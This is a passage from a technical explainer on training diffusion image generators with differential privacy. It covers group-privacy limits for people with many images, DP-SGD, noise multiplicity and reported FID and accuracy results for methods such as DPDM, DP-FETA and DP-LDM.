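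The bound has to weaken as the group grows if the model is to learn anything, so a better proof would not remove the problem. If the bound for a group of any size were as strong as the bound for one image, it would also hold for all 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, and a model trained on them would be nearly indistinguishable from one trained on nothing.

### Near-duplicates

The derivation applies to any k images, including k copies of one photograph saved at different sizes or uploaded by different people. The upper bound is most realistic for such near-duplicates, because almost identical images tend to produce almost identical gradients.

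The theorem gives two bounds for a photograph with 100 copies in the dataset, and neither helps much. The per-image bound covers the removal of only one copy, and the other 99 may still make a near-copy likely. The group bound compares the model with one trained without any of the copies. That second model is very unlikely to produce a near-copy, but the bound multiplies μ by k = 100. Even at ε = 1, kμ is about 27, and the upper limit on the probability of a near-copy is indistinguishable from 100%. Most of the images that Brown and colleagues (2022), in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, would call repeated secrets are harder to spot than copied photographs, but the same arithmetic applies.

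Most of the Stable Diffusion images that Carlini and colleagues extracted in 2023 had at least 100 near-duplicates. Private training with an ordinary per-image budget therefore offers the weakest guarantee for the kind of image that non-private training copies most readily. Deleting duplicates first can complement private training, but the deletion also uses the data, so the privacy analysis has to account for it. For example, if the rule were to delete every image that has a near-duplicate, adding one image could remove another, so a single image would change the training set in more than one place.

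Deleting duplicates doesn't help the woman with 20 photographs, provided the photographs really are different. They have no pixels in common, only her.

### A face as a general pattern

Under the guarantee, a model may learn what many images have in common, even when that is a fact about one person. If enough images show the same woman with a scar above her left eyebrow, the model may learn that she has it.

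Ponomareva and colleagues describe the same problem with text. If a customer talks to a banking assistant many times, per-conversation privacy may not stop a model from memorizing what the conversations have in common, such as the customer's account number. In a text-to-image model, the common element might be a face and the name in the captions. A model trained with a per-image guarantee on thousands of captioned pictures of a politician may well learn to draw him on request, as Stable Diffusion does with Barack Obama. This would not violate the guarantee, since no single picture of him had much effect on the model.

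The group bound also gives a minimum number of images that a model needs before it can learn something unusual. For the detail with a prior chance of 10⁻¹², a model trained at ε = 1 can't reproduce it with a probability above 1% unless at least 18 training images share it. At ε = 10, the minimum is three. A strict budget therefore gives some protection to people with a handful of pictures. Within the same training run, the published budget covers someone who appears once, but someone who appears in hundreds of pictures has practically no proven protection.

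### Images per person in CelebA

Researchers often test private image generators on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. *A Survey of Deep Facial Attribute Analysis* (2018) and *From A Glance to "Gotcha"* (2020) both report that it has 202,599 images of 10,177 people, an average of 19.9 per person. The survey also describes a common split whose training set has about 160,000 images of 8,000 people, or about 20 per person.

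The table's row for 20 images therefore applies to an average person in CelebA. At ε = 10, kμ is 40 and the Gaussian rule gives no meaningful limit. At ε = 1, it still limits the copying of an unguessable detail to about 5%, but it allows an almost perfect test of whether a given celebrity was in the training data.

Some people also have many more images than the average. In the face-generator experiments of Zareian Jahromi and colleagues, each CelebA identity contributed between 26 and 35 usable outputs, which suggests that many people in the dataset have more than 20 photographs. For a person with 30 images, the 5% ceiling on copying at ε = 1 rises to 84%. Some other face datasets have far more images per person. PubFig, according to the same survey, has 58,797 images of 200 people, or about 294 each.

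For CelebA this matters little in practice, because everyone in it is a public figure and the dataset is public. But papers use CelebA to show what private training could do for sensitive photographs of faces. The ε in "ε = 10 on CelebA" describes the protection of a single photograph, and a reader could easily take it to describe the protection of a person.

### Patches per patient in Camelyon17

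The gap is far wider in Camelyon17, a medical dataset on which Ghalebikesabi and colleagues fine-tuned a diffusion model with differential privacy. Its images are small patches cut from microscope scans of lymph nodes, each labelled by whether its centre contains tumour cells.

*1399 H&E-stained sentinel lymph node sections of breast cancer patients* (Litjens, Bandi and colleagues, 2018) reports that five Dutch medical centres contributed 1,000 slides to this part of the collection, each on the order of ten billion pixels. Outlining tumours exactly is slow, so experts did it for only 50 slides, ten from each centre. *WILDS*, a benchmark that tests how well models perform on unfamiliar data, uses patches from those 50. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (2021) reports 455,954 labelled patches.

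The training set covers three of the five hospitals. According to *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), its 302,436 patches come from 30 slides, so each slide contributed about 10,000 patches on average.

The number of patients is harder to establish. The collection has patient labels, but Litjens and colleagues created them by grouping slides into artificial patients, so that programmers could practise assigning a cancer stage to a whole case. The labels therefore can't be used to count real people. The 30 slides came from at most 30 people, and if any patient contributed more than one slide, the average number of patches per person is higher than 10,000.

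Ghalebikesabi and colleagues used the privacy budget (ε, δ) = (10, 3 · 10⁻⁶). Their δ is just below one divided by the number of training patches, and they define neighbouring datasets as differing in a single element, so the privacy unit is one patch. On the Gaussian curve, this budget corresponds to μ ≈ 1.9. For a patient with three patches, the upper bound on a membership test's true positive rate is 99.97% at a 1% false positive rate. For a patient with k = 10,000 patches, kμ is about 19,000.

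The proof is correct, but it covers only a single patch, which the researchers shrank to 32 × 32 pixels. A patient would have little reason to hide one patch. As with the hospital scans in the previous section, the sensitive fact is that the patient is in the collection at all, because everyone in it was a breast cancer patient.

A realistic attack would require tissue from the same person. Pathologists examine at least three sections of each sentinel lymph node, so a hospital may hold other slides that closely resemble the one in the dataset. Someone with one of these slides could test whether the model responds to it as it does to its training images. No one has shown that this works on this model, and Litjens and colleagues released the slides publicly anyway. But a hospital that applied the same method to confidential slides would have no useful bound on how well such a test could work.

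Patches from the same slides have a lot in common. In *WILDS* (2020), an ordinary classifier trained on the 30 slides reached 93.2% accuracy on other patches from the same slides and 70.3% on patches from a different hospital. The gap combines the effects of the patients' tissue and the hospital's staining and scanning, so it doesn't measure how recognizable a patient is, but it suggests that the 302,436 patches are far from independent.

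Adding more noise would not produce a useful guarantee here. Each patient accounts for at least a thirtieth of the training data on average, so noise strong enough to hide a patient's presence would also hide most of what the model could learn. Ponomareva and colleagues suggest that privately fine-tuning a language model typically requires at least tens of thousands of privacy units. If the same is roughly true of image models, CelebA has barely enough people for a useful per-person guarantee, and the Camelyon17 training set falls short by a factor of several hundred.

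### The argument that privacy does not follow record boundaries

A larger privacy unit would, in principle, solve this counting problem. If the unit were all images of a person, a guarantee at ε = 1 would cover the woman's 20 photographs together. Brown and colleagues object that no choice of unit is really satisfactory, at least for language.

They give the example of Alice, who tells Bob in a message that she is getting a divorce. Bob asks about custody of her children, and later mentions the divorce to Charlie. Suppose a language model is trained on everyone's messages, and the privacy unit is all the text that one user has written. The guarantee compares this model with one trained without Alice's messages. But both models are trained on Bob's messages, which reveal the divorce. Even if the unit is enlarged to include every conversation Alice took part in, it doesn't include the conversation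 between Bob and Charlie.

Brown and colleagues argue that differential privacy protects a person only as well as withholding that person's data would. This is enough if the data about a person is the same as the data that person contributed, but people constantly record information about others. In one email they found, an employee sent his wife's social security number to a colleague. The wife had contributed nothing to the dataset, so there was no record of hers to remove.

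Brown and colleagues also reject the idea that large groups need less protection because information known to many people is less sensitive. More than 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers, a leak of financial documents, among themselves for over a year before publication, and kept the material secret throughout. A company's credit card number may appear in hundreds of internal emails. In both cases k is large, so kε is too and the guarantee is weak, but the need for secrecy is as great as ever. They conclude that there is no value of k above which one can safely treat information as harmless.

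Ideally, they write, the unit of privacy would be the secret, so that the model would hardly change if every trace of Alice's divorce were removed from the data. But then someone would have to find every trace, including Bob's question about custody. Differential privacy is attractive precisely because no one has to decide what is sensitive.

People appear in photographs that friends, employers and strangers took, and those photographs may be stored in someone else's account. Grouping a dataset by uploader would therefore give the wrong unit of privacy. Group photographs also belong to several people at once, which per-person training methods have to handle. A photograph can also reveal things about someone who isn't in it, for example by showing the inside of their home.

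However, the objection is weaker for faces than for secrets in conversation. Software can group photographs by face with some reliability, while finding every sentence that alludes to a divorce requires understanding the people involved. Medical images usually come with a patient number. A per-person unit is therefore a realistic approximation for many image collections, though the grouping will miss some pictures and wrongly include others.

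### Where one image per person is enough

Brown and colleagues accept that differential privacy suits some kinds of data, such as datasets in which each person contributes one record containing sensitive facts about them, like whether they have a certain disease. In that case the per-image and per-person guarantees are identical, and everything in the previous section about a single image applies to a person. Ponomareva and colleagues note that researchers working on private tabular data usually state explicitly that they assume at most one row per user.

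Some image datasets already contain only one image per person. A collection of passport photographs might, as might a screening programme that takes one picture of each participant. A developer can make other datasets meet this condition by keeping one scan per patient and discarding the rest, but this removes training data, sometimes most of it. Keeping one patch per patient would reduce the Camelyon17 training set to 30 images or fewer. The dataset also has to be free of near-duplicates, and nobody should be recognizable in another person's picture.

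Real records rarely satisfy such conditions perfectly. Ponomareva and colleagues point out that some people have several accounts and others share one, so a system protects user IDs rather than people. The harm from a mistake depends heavily on the privacy budget. If a dataset meant to have one scan per patient accidentally includes a second scan of someone, the highest possible true positive rate for a membership test at 1% false positives rises from 2.0% to 3.7% at ε = 1, and from 37% to 95% at ε = 10.

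## Training experiments without public data

A privacy guarantee is useful only if a training method can satisfy it and still produce a good model. The hardest test is to start from random weights and train only on the sensitive images, so that the privacy budget covers everything the model learns. Researchers have trained good models this way on handwritten digits and less good ones on small pictures of faces. Results on varied photographs, such as those in CIFAR-10, have been poor.

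### One step of DP-SGD

The diffusion models in this section all train with DP-SGD. In the version that Dockhorn and colleagues use, each step goes as follows:

1. Pick a batch. Each of the N training images enters it with probability B/N, independently of the others, which is called Poisson sampling. B is the expected batch size, and the actual size varies a little from step to step.
2. For each image in the batch, add diffusion noise, compute the loss, and compute its gradient g. The gradient has one number per weight, which gives the effect of a small change in that weight on the loss.
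3. Clip each gradient by multiplying it by min(1, C/‖g‖). Gradients longer than C shrink to length C, and shorter ones stay as they are.
4. Add up the clipped gradients.
5. For every weight, draw a random number from a normal distribution with standard deviation σC and add it to the sum.
6. Divide the result by B and use it to update the weights.
7. Add the privacy cost of the step to a running total.

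The noise multiplier σ sets the strength of the privacy noise, which is separate from the diffusion noise that the network learns to remove.

Adding or removing one image changes the sum of clipped gradients by at most C, however unusual the image is. For an image that is certain to be in the batch, a single step is therefore the Gaussian mechanism with μ = 1/σ. Dividing by the expected batch size avoids a small leak, because the actual size depends on whether the image is in the batch.

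Dockhorn and colleagues add up the privacy loss over many steps using Rényi differential privacy, which measures how far apart the outcomes with and without an image are, using an adjustable parameter α greater than 1. Each step adds at most α/(2σ²) to the privacy loss, and a total of R converts to ε = R + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1). One can choose the α that gives the smallest ε.

Choosing batches at random greatly lowers the ε of an MNIST model trained by Ghalebikesabi and colleagues. They trained it on 60,000 images of handwritten digits for 4,000 steps, with σ = 2.852 and B = 4,096. If every image took part in every step, the total would be about 246α, and the best conversion at δ = 10⁻⁵ would give ε ≈ 350. But each image has a 6.8% chance of entering a batch, so it takes part in about 273 steps, and an attacker doesn't know which. Accounting for this gives the published budget of ε = 10. In practice,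 researchers fix the budget, the batch size and the number of steps, then solve for the σ that uses exactly that budget.

DPGEN, a 2022 method, was an attempt to train a close relative of a diffusion model privately. It randomly either kept each training image or swapped it for another. Surveys use the same technique to protect people's answers, and it works if the list of possible answers is fixed in advance, but DPGEN took its replacements from the training set itself. Dockhorn and colleagues prove that an outcome containing a particular photograph therefore has probability zero if the photograph was not in the data, so the method can't satisfy its claimed guarantee for any ε.

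### Why diffusion models are hard to train this way

In their 2023 extraction study, Carlini and colleagues tried to train a diffusion model on CIFAR-10 with DP-SGD. Training diverged even at ε around 50, a privacy budget too loose to have limited membership inference much.

One difficulty is that the loss is very noisy. The same image can give a high or low loss, and a different gradient, depending on which noise level and noise sample the training step draws. Ordinary training averages out this variation by running for a long time. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues point out that a standard diffusion model for CIFAR-10 trains for 800,000 steps with batches of 128, while an image classifier needs fewer than 80,000. In private training, every step uses up some of the privacy budget, so a longer run needs more privacy noise in each step.

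Larger networks also receive more privacy noise in total. DP-SGD adds independent random noise to each weight's gradient, so for a network with p weights, the noise vector has length about σC√p. (The paper by Dockhorn and colleagues gives a linear increase with p, but its update rule implies the square root.) Quadrupling the number of weights therefore doubles the length of the noise, while the limit on each image's gradient remains C.

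The MNIST model of Ghalebikesabi and colleagues has 4.2 million weights, which is small for a diffusion model. Its privacy noise has length

2.852 · C · √4,200,000 ≈ 5,800C

The sum of the clipped gradients from 4,096 images is at most 4,096C long, and reaches that length only if every gradient has length C and they all point in the same direction. If gradients of length C were all at right angles to one another, their sum would have length 64C, about 1/90 the length of the noise.

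A model can still learn from such updates because the noise is spread over 4.2 million directions, and its standard deviation in any one of them is only 2.85C. If each image's gradient has 1% of its length in one useful direction, these contributions add up to 41C, about 14 times the typical noise in that direction. The useful part also accumulates from step to step, while independent noise partly cancels. However, the noise in all the other directions still moves the weights at random, and a larger network has more of those directions.

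### Small networks and large batches

Dockhorn and colleagues were the first to train diffusion models with DP-SGD, using a method they call DPDM. Earlier work on private image generation had mostly used GANs, which are hard to train even without privacy noise. A diffusion network has a simpler loss and doesn't have to produce a whole image in one step. To check that its task is easier, they trained a GAN and a diffusion model of about the same size on points from nine clusters in a plane. The diffusion network learned a much smoother function. Because images are far more complex than two-dimensional points, the method's results on real datasets are stronger evidence for diffusion than this experiment.

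DPDM uses very small networks, with 1.75 million weights for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing) and 1.80 million for CelebA. The best non-private generator for CIFAR-10 at the time had more than 100 million. Smaller networks gave better results in these experiments and were easier to fit in memory, since DP-SGD needs a separate gradient for every image. But studies of private image classifiers have found that larger networks can do better, and a 4.2-million-weight model by Ghalebikesabi and colleagues later did slightly better than DPDM on MNIST. That model also differed from DPDM in several other ways, so the best size is still unclear.

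Training used large batches of 4,096 images for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 2,048 for CelebA, where memory limited the size. DP-SGD adds noise once per batch, so a larger batch raises the signal relative to the noise. But each image is then used in more steps, which requires a higher σ. In a larger dataset, each image enters a batch less often, so σ can be lower. At ε = 10, the CelebA model needed σ = 1.30, compared with 2.49 for the MNIST model, even though the δ for CelebA was ten times as strict.

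A clipping length of C = 1 worked well. Smaller values made little difference, and larger ones made the results much worse. This is expected because the noise is proportional to C. When C is below the length of most gradients, lowering it shrinks the signal and the noise together. Once C is above that length, raising it further only adds noise. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues used C = 0.001 in most of their experiments because their gradients were short.

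Dockhorn and colleagues also generate images with a running average of the weights over recent training steps. The averaging cancels part of the noise added for privacy, and it does not weaken the privacy guarantee because it is post-processing.

### Which noise levels to train on

Training can spend more time on some levels of diffusion noise than on others. The network learns a picture's overall layout at heavy noise levels and its fine detail at light ones. Layout is easier to learn in ordinary training, but with strong privacy noise the network can fail to learn even that, and a picture without layout is useless even if its texture is good.

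This makes the choice of noise levels more important at small ε. Dockhorn and colleagues compared four published recipes for diffusion training, two of which did badly at every budget. The two good ones, v-prediction and EDM, differ mainly in their noise levels. With pixel values running from −1 to 1, about half of the noise levels v-prediction draws have a standard deviation above 1, compared with 16% for EDM. On MNIST at ε = 0.2, a classifier trained on images from the v-prediction model was 84.4% accurate on real digits, compared with 49.2% for EDM. At ε = 1 and ε = 10 the two were about equal, though EDM had a slightly better FID. The pattern was weaker on Fashion-MNIST, where v-prediction had higher accuracy at ε = 0.2 but a worse FID.

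On MNIST, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues took 90% of their draws from time steps 200 to 800 out of 1,000, where uniform sampling would take 60%. Accuracy rose from 98.2% to 98.6%, or about 40 more digits classified correctly in the test set of 10,000. They call these time steps moderate, but with the usual linear schedule, a picture at step 800 is already almost pure noise. Their choice is therefore compatible with the preference for heavy noise, and both groups reduced the time spent on nearly clean pictures.

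### Noise multiplicity

The noisy loss has a remedy that costs computing time and no privacy. Instead of adding noise to an image once, noise multiplicity does it K times and averages the losses before clipping. For an image x, one draws K noise levels s₁, …, s_K and K fields of noise n₁, …, n_K at those levels, and uses the loss

(1/K) · Σ λ(s_k) · ‖D(x + n_k, s_k) − x‖²

where D is the network's guess at the clean image and λ gives each noise level a weight. Setting K = 1 gives ordinary diffusion training.

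Dockhorn and colleagues prove that the variance of this loss falls as 1/K, because the loss averages K independent draws of the same random quantity. With K = 32, the random error is about 5.7 times smaller than with K = 1. The averaging reduces only the randomness from the diffusion noise and leaves the differences between images and the privacy noise unchanged.

The privacy loss stays the same because the image still contributes a single gradient, which DP-SGD clips to length C. If the K noisy versions entered the batch as separate examples, one image could change the gradient sum by up to KC.

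Averaging before clipping helps even when privacy noise dominates, as an example with made-up lengths shows. Suppose an image's gradient consists of a useful part of length 1 and a random part of length 3 at right angles to it. Its total length is √10 ≈ 3.16, so clipping to C = 1 leaves a useful part of 0.32. Averaging with K = 32 shrinks the random part to 0.53 and the total length to 1.13, so clipping then leaves a useful part of 0.88. The update contains 2.8 times as much signal for the same amount of privacy noise. If clipping came first, the random part would take up most of the permitted length.

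Dockhorn and colleagues tested this at ε = 1 by changing only K. They measured downstream accuracy with a small convolutional network, a common type of image classifier.

| K | MNIST FID | MNIST accuracy | Fashion-MNIST FID | Fashion-MNIST accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9 | 91.7% | 72.5 | 75.9% |
| 2 | 60.1 | 93.1% | 61.4 | 77.4% |
| 4 | 57.1 | 92.8% | 61.1 | 77.0% |
| 8 | 44.8 | 94.1% | 58.2 | 77.4% |
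| 16 | 36.9 | 94.2% | 58.5 | 78.8% |
| 32 | 34.8 | 94.4% | 57.7 | 77.1% |

On MNIST, FID fell by more than half and was levelling off by K = 32. On Fashion-MNIST, most of the gain came from the first doubling of K, after which accuracy varied by a point or two with no clear trend.

Ghalebikesabi and colleagues combined the technique with random flips and crops of each image. Their results kept improving up to 128 versions per image, where they stopped because of the computation required. Their MNIST run processed 4,000 × 4,096 × 128, or about 2.1 billion, noisy images, compared with about 100 million for the standard non-private CIFAR-10 model mentioned above. Dockhorn and colleagues trained on eight GPUs for about a day on MNIST and about four days on CelebA.

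### Results on digits, clothing and faces

The table gives the main DPDM results, the length of the privacy noise, and the maximum length of the summed gradients in an average batch. δ is 10⁻⁵ for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 10⁻⁶ for CelebA, whose images are 32 × 32 pixels.

| Dataset | ε | Noise length | Longest gradient sum | Best FID | Best downstream accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.2 | 109,000C | 4,096C | 61.9 | 86.3% |
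| MNIST | 1 | 24,200C | 4,096C | 23.4 | 95.3% |
| MNIST | 10 | 3,300C | 4,096C | 5.0 | 98.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.2 | 109,000C | 4,096C | 78.4 | 72.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1 | 24,200C | 4,096C | 37.8 | 79.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 3,300C | 4,096C | 18.6 | 86.2% |
| CelebA | 1 | 11,800C | 2,048C | 71.8 | not reported |
| CelebA | 10 | 1,750C | 2,048C | 21.1 | not reported |

Lowering ε from 10 to 1 multiplies the noise by about seven on all three datasets. Accuracy on MNIST falls by less than three points. The CelebA images degrade more, and their FID more than triples.

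These were large improvements at the time. The best earlier results on MNIST at ε = 1 were an FID of 56.2, from a GAN, and an accuracy of 81.5%, from a different method. On CelebA at ε = 10, the best earlier FID in the comparison was 189.5.

The last two columns come from the same trained models but different generated images, so a user can't get both figures at once. Generation can add a little fresh noise after each denoising step, which can help the model correct earlier errors. On MNIST at ε = 1, adding none gave an FID of 50.4, while the best setting gave 23.4. At ε = 0.2, the setting with the best FID produced good-looking but repetitive digits, and a classifier trained on them was only 71.9% accurate. A different setting gave 86.3% accuracy but an FID of 104. Dockhorn and colleagues did not count the privacy loss from using the sensitive data to choose their settings.

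FID is also a doubtful measure for MNIST because it relies on a network trained on colour photographs, which look very different from grey digits. An FID of 5.0 on MNIST therefore can't be compared with one of 2.9 on CIFAR-10.

A developer who only needs one classifier could skip the generator and train the classifier directly with DP-SGD. Dockhorn and colleagues compared the two approaches on MNIST. At ε = 1, a convolutional network trained on the real digits with DP-SGD was 88.2% accurate, while the same network trained on synthetic digits reached 95.3%. For logistic regression, a much simpler classifier, direct training was more accurate, at 89.1% compared with 86.7%. But the result for convolutional networks depends on how well the private classifier is trained. At ε = 10, it reached 96.4% in this comparison, but Ghalebikesabi and colleagues got 99.1% with better training methods, more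 than either group achieved with synthetic digits. The advantage of a generator is that its images can be used for any number of later tasks with no further privacy loss.

Larger images are harder to generate well. On CelebA at 64 × 64 pixels and ε = 10, Dockhorn and colleagues obtained an FID of 78.3, with recognizable but distorted faces. They used a lower noise multiplicity (K = 8) for this run, which may explain part of the decline.

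### Results on varied photographs

MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CelebA each show one type of subject, centred and at about the same size. CIFAR-10 shows animals and vehicles in many positions, with different lighting and backgrounds. It also has fewer than a third as many training images as CelebA, so training uses each image more often and requires more noise to hide its influence.

DPDM reached an FID of 97.7 on CIFAR-10 at a privacy budget of (ε, δ) = (10, 10⁻⁵), compared with about 3 for the non-private diffusion models from which Carlini and colleagues extracted training images. Its samples have plausible colours and textures but no clear objects. A model this poor can hardly reproduce a training photograph, even without a privacy guarantee, but it also has little practical use. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues later used public pretraining to reduce the FID to 9.8 at the same budget.

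Dockhorn and colleagues also trained on ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs, shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels. The FID was 61.3 at ε = 10, even though they could only train for 100 passes over the data with K = 8, compared with 500 passes with K = 32 for CIFAR-10. They suggest that private diffusion models will improve with larger datasets. The theory supports this, since each image in a larger dataset has less influence to hide. But the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 FIDs are weak evidence for it because they use different reference images, and the ImageNet samples don't show clear objects either.

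### Starting with averages of the sensitive images

DPDM learns everything through noisy gradients, even simple facts, such as that a face is an oval with two dark spots in the upper half. A blurry average of many faces shows this too, and publishing an average privately uses much less of the privacy budget than training a network. DP-FETA, the method introduced in *From Easy to Hard* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2025), is based on this idea.

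The first stage makes a small set of "central images":

1. Draw a random sample of the sensitive images.
2. Limit the overall brightness of each one, which plays the same role as clipping a gradient.
3. Average them pixel by pixel. One image can only shift the average slightly.
4. Add Gaussian noise in proportion to the largest possible shift.
5. Repeat with new samples until there are enough averages, 50 for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 500 for CelebA and Camelyon17.

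If the images have labels, the method computes averages for each class. A second version uses the most common value of each pixel instead of the mean, but it gave slightly worse results overall.

The diffusion model then goes through 2,000 to 2,500 steps of ordinary training on these noisy averages. Because the averages are already private, this training adds no privacy loss. The model easily overfits to so few images, so each one gets two random changes, such as a rotation. The second stage trains the model on the real images using DP-SGD with the same settings as DPDM.

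Li and colleagues ran both methods themselves. The table gives FID for the version with mean images.

| Dataset | DPDM, ε = 1 | DP-FETA, ε = 1 | DPDM, ε = 10 | DP-FETA, ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 23.4 | 8.5 | 5.0 | 2.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 37.8 | 25.6 | 18.6 | 12.4 |
| CelebA | 77.1 | 41.5 | 24.0 | 16.1 |
| Camelyon17 | 57.1 | 52.8 | 45.8 | 42.5 |

The DPDM figures for CelebA are somewhat worse than the 71.8 and 21.1 reported in the original DPDM paper, but DP-FETA also does much better than those. The gains are largest where privacy noise is strongest. At ε = 1, the version warmed up on most-common-value images needed only 18% of the DP-SGD steps to match the final FID of a model without the warm-up.

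Downstream accuracy at ε = 1 rose from 93.4% with DPDM to 96.5% with DP-FETA on MNIST, and from 73.6% to 82.1% on Fashion-MNIST. These comparisons slightly favor DP-FETA because the DPDM accuracies are those Dockhorn and colleagues report for generation settings tuned for FID. With settings tuned for accuracy, they had reached 95.3% and 79.4%, which reduces the gains to 1.2 and 2.7 points.

The averages use up part of the privacy budget, so the DP-SGD stage needs more noise. Fifty averages on MNIST raise the noise multiplier only from 12.8 to 13.2. With 1,250 averages it rises to 40.0, and accuracy drops to 93.3%, below the 94.1% that Li and colleagues measured with no warm-up. They also calculated the total privacy loss more exactly, which lowered the multiplier from 13.2 to 12.2 at the same ε. MNIST FID improved by only 0.1, so loose accounting explains very little of the quality lost to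 privacy.

Averaging images helps only if they resemble one another. Averages of the digit 3 still look like a 3, and averages of faces look like a face. The averages from Camelyon17 show little more than the pink of the stained tissue, and that dataset had the smallest improvement. Li and colleagues acknowledge that averages of very different images may contain nothing useful. They report no results for CIFAR-10, where the average of dogs in different poses would presumably be a brown blur. FETA-Pro (2026) also trains the model on coarse features of the sensitive images before the details.

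## Experiments with public pretraining and private fine-tuning

A network that starts from random weights has to use its privacy budget to learn even things that aren't secret, such as what edges, fur and shadows look like. Public pretraining with private fine-tuning lets it learn these from public images instead. A developer first trains the network without privacy noise on images treated as public, then adapts it to the sensitive images with DP-SGD. The privacy guarantee covers only the images used in the second stage. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 10, this approach lowered the FID of a private diffusion model from 97.7 to 9.8.

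### What pretraining changes

The 9.8 comes from a February 2023 experiment by Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, which is the starting point for most later work. Their network has 80.4 million weights, about 45 times as many as the networks Dockhorn and colleagues trained from scratch. They pretrained it for 200,000 steps on ImageNet32, which is ImageNet shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, then trained it privately for 200 steps. With the published batch size of 16,384 images, the private stage makes about 70 passes over CIFAR-10, compared with 500 in the run from scratch.

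They adjusted the noise multiplier to fit the budget, and these settings imply a value of about 3. The privacy noise in each step was then about 3 · C · √80,400,000 ≈ 27,000C long, where C is the clipping length, while the summed gradients of a batch could be at most 16,384C long. Their MNIST run from scratch had slightly less noise relative to the limit on the gradients, at 5,800C against 4,096C. So pretraining helps because the network needs few steps, not because each step is less noisy. The pretrained weights already produce natural-looking pictures, and fine-tuning only has to shift those pictures toward the sensitive dataset.

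The same reasoning led Ghalebikesabi and colleagues to change how often they trained the network on each noise level. A pretrained network can already remove a little noise from any photograph, and can turn almost pure noise into something vaguely like a photograph. At intermediate noise levels, it has to infer what the picture shows, which depends on the dataset. They therefore took 78.5% of their draws from time steps 30 to 600 out of 1,000, compared with 57% under uniform sampling. This lowered the FID from 11.6 to 9.8. As on MNIST, they used noise multiplicity with 128 versions of each image.

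The best earlier FID on CIFAR-10 at ε = 10 was 26.8, from a different kind of generator that also used ImageNet. The new method did slightly better even at ε = 1, with an FID of about 25. The number of steps was proportional to ε, so the run at ε = 1 had only about 20 steps.

The researchers tested whether such a lightly adjusted model still generates ImageNet pictures. They trained a classifier that could tell the two datasets apart with 98% accuracy, and it classified 92% of the 50,000 generated pictures as CIFAR-10.

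### Classifiers trained on the generated pictures

A classifier trained on 50,000 generated pictures, as many as the real training set contains, was 72.9% accurate on real CIFAR-10 photographs. Training on a million generated pictures raised accuracy to 86.0% without weakening the privacy guarantee. On MNIST, generating more pictures made almost no difference.

Pretraining the classifier on ImageNet32 had about the same effect as generating more images. It raised accuracy to 86.6% with only 50,000 generated images, and using more then added little. Combining the votes of five classifiers gave the best accuracy, 88.0%.

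This is still well below the accuracy a developer can get by privately training a classifier on the real photographs. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues cite 96.6% for that approach at ε = 8 and nearly 95% at ε = 1, also with pretraining. A developer who needs only one CIFAR-10 classifier would therefore lose more than eight percentage points of accuracy by using the generator.

A generator is more useful to someone who wants to compare many models. The researchers trained three kinds of classifier with various settings on generated images, then again on real ones. The two resulting rankings largely agreed, and the setting that looked best on generated data was the best or second best on real data. The ranking was less reliable among settings for the same kind of classifier, so the researchers recommend using generated data only as a rough guide.

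### A medical dataset that looks nothing like ImageNet

ImageNet and CIFAR-10 both contain photographs of animals and vehicles, which makes CIFAR-10 an easy case for pretraining. Camelyon17 is a harder case because it contains patches of stained lymph node tissue. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues fine-tuned the same pretrained network on Camelyon17 at ε = 10, again for 200 steps at 32 × 32 pixels.

A classifier trained on the generated patches was 91.1% accurate on real patches from a hospital that contributed no training data. The paper's best private classifier trained on the real patches reached 90.5%, and the best published non-private classifier reached 96.5%. Here, using the generator did not reduce accuracy compared with direct private training. One possible reason is that synthetic patches reproduce fewer of the staining quirks of particular hospitals.

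Part of the 91.1% comes from the classifier's pretraining on ImageNet32. The researchers also chose the generator's settings by measuring FID against the sensitive patches. The stated privacy budget covers only the fine-tuning run, so it excludes whatever choosing the settings revealed about those patches.

It isn't clear that pretraining on photographs makes generated tissue patches look better. DP-LDM, a later method with ImageNet pretraining, had an FID of 64.9 on Camelyon17 at ε = 10, while DP-FETA, which uses no public images, had 42.5 at the same ε. The figures come from different papers and may not be strictly comparable, but they don't suggest that pretraining helps.

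### Training only the attention layers

Most later methods train fewer weights with DP-SGD. This reduces the total privacy noise added to the weights but leaves ε unchanged, because the privacy calculation depends on the clipping length, the noise multiplier, the batch size and the number of steps, not the number of trained weights.

*DP-LDMs* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to a latent diffusion model. Both the network that compresses images and the diffusion network are pretrained on public data. DP-SGD then updates only the attention layers and, where the model takes a label or prompt, the small component that encodes it.

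An attention layer lets each part of a picture draw on information from other parts, or from the prompt. It multiplies its inputs by three trained matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value for every position. With these stacked in Q, K and V, and d the length of a key, the output is

softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · V

so each position receives a weighted average of the values, with the most weight on those whose keys match its query. Liu and colleagues argue that moving from one dataset to another mainly changes what the network should pay attention to. The basic visual features, which other layers compute, can stay as they are.

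Their CIFAR-10 experiments support this choice. In each row of the table, DP-SGD trained only one part of the network.

| Part trained on CIFAR-10 | FID, ε = 1 | FID, ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention layers in the second half of the network | 22.9 | 8.4 |
| All layers in the output half | 57.2 | 45.8 |
| All layers in the input half | 70.4 | 54.2 |
| Residual blocks, which compute visual features | 149.7 | 105.5 |

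Training the attention layers throughout the network gave an FID of 25.8 at ε = 10, three times the best value. The position of the trained weights in the network therefore matters at least as much as their type. Choosing which layers to train by comparing results on the sensitive data would use some of the privacy budget.

The 8.4 is only slightly better than the 9.8 of Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, but the newer method needs much less computation. Liu and colleagues needed 15 hours on one modest graphics card for the private stage and 192 for pretraining, and they cite an estimate of 1,250 hours on a faster card for the earlier method. On Camelyon17, a classifier trained on their patches reached 85.4%, compared with 91.1% for the earlier method, though the classifier of Liu and colleagues had no pretraining.

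Large batches helped again. On 64 × 64 pixel faces at ε = 10, raising the batch size from 512 to 8,192 lowered the FID from 17.2 to 14.3.

### Low-rank updates

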